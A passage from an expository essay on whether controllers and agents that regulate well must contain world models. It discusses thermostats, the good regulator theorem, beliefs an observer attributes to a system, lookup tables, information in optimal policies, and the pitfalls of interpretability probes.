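The same tolerance makes the criterion harder for real controllers to meet. A thermostat that keeps a noisy room within a margin has to react to the noise, so it violates the condition that the rock satisfies. Rounding small errors down to zero lets the thermostat qualify, but it also lets more objects like the rock qualify.

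### Two clocks

Harwood gives a simpler example of two clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. Both show the right time, so the state of each gives the state of the other. But if someone moves the hands of the Brighton clock, the Aberystwyth clock keeps running as before. Harwood expects an agent's model to change when the world does, while the abstract theorem establishes only a correlation. It can hardly establish more, because it assumes that the controller runs without input while regulation is perfect.

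Responding to changes is not enough to count as a model either. The thermostat with u = −kx responds to a new draught almost at once but stores nothing, whereas an integrator both stores the signal and corrects it.

| System | Signal continues without input | Adjusts when the world changes |
|---|---|---|
| One clock as a model of the other | Yes | No |
| Thermostat, gain only | No | Yes |
| Thermostat with an integrator | Yes | Yes |
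| Thermostat with a leaky integrator | For a while | Yes |

The last row shows how a tolerance affects these two tests. The leaky integrator that kept the room within 0.01 degrees would lose half its stored signal in six hours. Whether it holds the signal long enough to count as a model depends on the purpose.

Harwood also notes that the correspondence covers only the target states. An agent that has to bring the world from a bad state to a good one presumably needs to represent the bad states too.

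### Beliefs that an observer attributes

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that Conant and Ashby's theorem establishes this only for regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Research on artificial life has also produced many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo and colleagues nevertheless prove a theorem for all good regulators, by changing what it means to have a model. They say a system has a model if an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its environment.

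The observer first chooses a *good set* of acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state. The agent is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset, called the *regulating set*, that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The belief attributed to an agent in a given state is the set of all environment states paired with that state in the regulating set.

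Suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. The temperature rises by one degree per step with the heater on and falls by one with it off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 24 degrees or above and on at 20 or below. The largest regulating set then contains temperatures from 19 to 24 with the heater on and from 20 to 25 with it off. So the observer can say that the thermostat, while heating, "believes" the temperature is between 19 and 24.

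After each action and sensor reading, the agent's new belief must include every environment state that is still possible, though it may include others, as if the agent had forgotten something. This follows from the definition, because if the present combination is in the regulating set, so is the next one, and the next environment state is therefore on the list for the agent's next state. Because the regulating set lies inside the good set, the agent always "believes" that its goal is met.

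Here a tolerance makes the required belief less precise. If the temperature had to be exactly 22 degrees, the belief would have to be that it is exactly 22, but with a range of 19 to 25, a vague belief is enough. The belief about the disturbance can be vaguer still. In a step-by-step version of the room with k = 100, the observer could attribute to the controller only the belief that the draught never exceeds 1 degree per hour, which is all its designer needed to know.

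The theorem also covers a doorstop, which has only one state and so a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this but do not recommend taking that belief seriously, and they contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as evidence comes in. A wide tolerance lets more systems like the doorstop count as good regulators. For example, if the tolerated range is 19 to 25 degrees and mild weather keeps the room within it, even an unplugged thermostat is a good regulator.

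The theorem's generality makes it less informative. A system has a model of this kind if and only if it regulates, so learning that it has one adds nothing to knowing that it regulates. How much the beliefs depend on the agent's observations could be informative, but the theorem sets no minimum for this. Different observers may also choose different good sets and regulating sets, and so attribute different beliefs to the same system.

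*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* derives similar beliefs from Wonham's conditions. It defines a model as a map that takes the states of one system onto those of a simpler one and preserves how they change. Reversing the map gives the set of world states that each controller state could stand for. For example, when the 12-state controller for a heating schedule that repeats every 12 hours is in its third state, it "believes" that the time is either 3 a.m. or 3 p.m. An hour later, it "believes" that the time is either 4 a.m. or 4 p.m.

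The paper proves that this is a special case of Bayesian filtering, the standard way of updating beliefs about a changing hidden state, with possibilities instead of probabilities. It is a very limited case because observations never affect the beliefs. Once a tolerance and noise force the controller to react to its input, the map no longer exists in this form, but the more general notion of attributed beliefs still applies. The paper also stresses that the map is part of a designer's description of the two systems, not a mechanism inside either.

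### Passing a test from a table

A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table of only about 550,000 entries. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game, so they do not treat perfect accuracy as proof of one.

The delivery robot could pass its test in the same way. A table with the right answers to all 102,000 bets in the 20-state environment takes about 13 kilobytes. A tester who queries a robot that uses this table recovers the transition probabilities as accurately as from a robot that plans. The table therefore provides recoverable information, but the robot has no answer for goals outside the table. A finite test supports, at most, a claim about recoverable information over the tested goals. If the tester draws those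 goals at random, the claim extends statistically to the collection they came from, but no further.

The size of the collection matters too. The full set of goals in this environment is far too large to store in a table, so an agent that succeeds at a random sample from it must derive its answers from something more compact.

Compressing a table can turn it into a model. For each transition, the right answers all follow from the switching threshold k*, which also gives the estimate of P. A robot that stores only these 2,000 thresholds and compares each bet with the relevant one is predicting and choosing in a rudimentary way, so no sharp line separates a table from a mechanism. But an agent may also compress its answers into rules of thumb that work only for goals like the tested ones.

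*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how narrow a compact model can be. The environment contains a hidden coin. The agent can either toss the coin again or leave it alone, and after each action it gets an unreliable reading of the coin. An agent that can leave the coin alone indefinitely may become ever more certain of how it landed, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states. One controller leaves the coin alone once or twice and then tosses it again, and five states are enough to predict everything that happens under this controller. A model learned from records of its behaviour may therefore describe only how this controller and the environment interact, not what other actions would lead to.

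### How many bits an optimal policy carries

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much one can learn about an environment from an agent with a single goal. The environment has n states and m actions, and the observer initially considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely. The agent sees the true state, has no memory and never chooses at random, so its policy is a list with one action for each state. Its goal is to collect rewards, which depend only on the state and are not the same in every state. If the policy is exactly optimal, it carries

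n log₂ m

bits of information about the environment.

The proof groups the possible environments by which of the mⁿ policies is optimal. Ties have probability zero. Swapping the effects of two actions in some of the states turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an equally likely one where another is optimal, so the groups are all equally likely. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the environment down to one of these mⁿ groups. This holds for discounted reward, long-run average reward and total reward over more than one step.

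With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy carries 46 bits, while 1,900 independent probabilities define the environment. Storing the policy as a table, with 20 entries and five options for each, takes the same 46 bits. The theorem is therefore about recoverable information, and Harwood and colleagues say explicitly that it does not specify the form of any internal model.

They leave open how much information a policy carries if its performance is only within some δ of the best. If δ limits the share of states in which the agent picks a wrong action, information theory gives a lower bound. An agent that is wrong in 10 per cent of the states on average still carries at least 33 of the 46 bits.

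A limit on lost reward is a much weaker requirement than exact optimality. Suppose there are 10,000 states, half with a reward of nearly 1 and half with a reward of nearly 0. If every set of transition probabilities is equally likely, almost every action leads to a rewarding state with probability close to 0.5, with a typical deviation of 0.005. An optimal policy with five actions available earns about 0.506 per step. A policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment earns about 0.500, or 1 per cent less. A policy can therefore come within 2 per cent of the optimal reward without containing any information about the environment, whereas exact optimality implies 23,000 bits.

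In a large enough environment of this kind, any positive tolerance removes the need for a model, much as high gain does for the thermostat. In most real environments, a wrong action often leads to a very different state from the right one. A nearly optimal policy therefore probably contains a good deal of information about the environment, but proving this would require an assumption about how much the choice of action matters.

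### Searching for a mechanism

Finding a mechanism requires looking inside the system. Li and colleagues propose that a neural network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, translates its internal activity into a simplified state of the world. An equally simple function must not recover that state from the network's input alone, or the network has not learned anything. Researchers can then alter the internal activity to test whether the network uses the model. This definition covers only the present state of the world, so a network can meet it without predicting what any action would do.

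The restriction to simple functions is essential. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study a stricter test, in which changing a network's internal activity must have the same effect on its output as changing the matching variable in an algorithm. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation between activity and variables can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, language models with random, untrained weights perfectly matched an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence, so the match came from how the observers described the system, as with the rock.

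Researchers usually have to accept imperfect matches, because trained networks make mistakes. On a simpler task, untrained networks scored over 80 per cent with complicated translations. A score of 80 per cent in a trained network is therefore weak evidence unless the same method scores clearly lower on an untrained one.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear translations can mislead too. Suppose a language model correctly chooses between "is" and "are", and we add a neuron that registers the gender of the sentence's subject but has no effect on anything. A linear translation can combine this neuron's activity with the direction in the network that controls the verb. Altering the combination then changes the verb according to gender, as if the network followed a rule that women take "are". Sutter and colleagues found similar false features in real language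 models, both in grammatical agreement and in two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under such changes is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description of a network. Evidence for a mechanism would also have to show that the network makes the same connection without interference.
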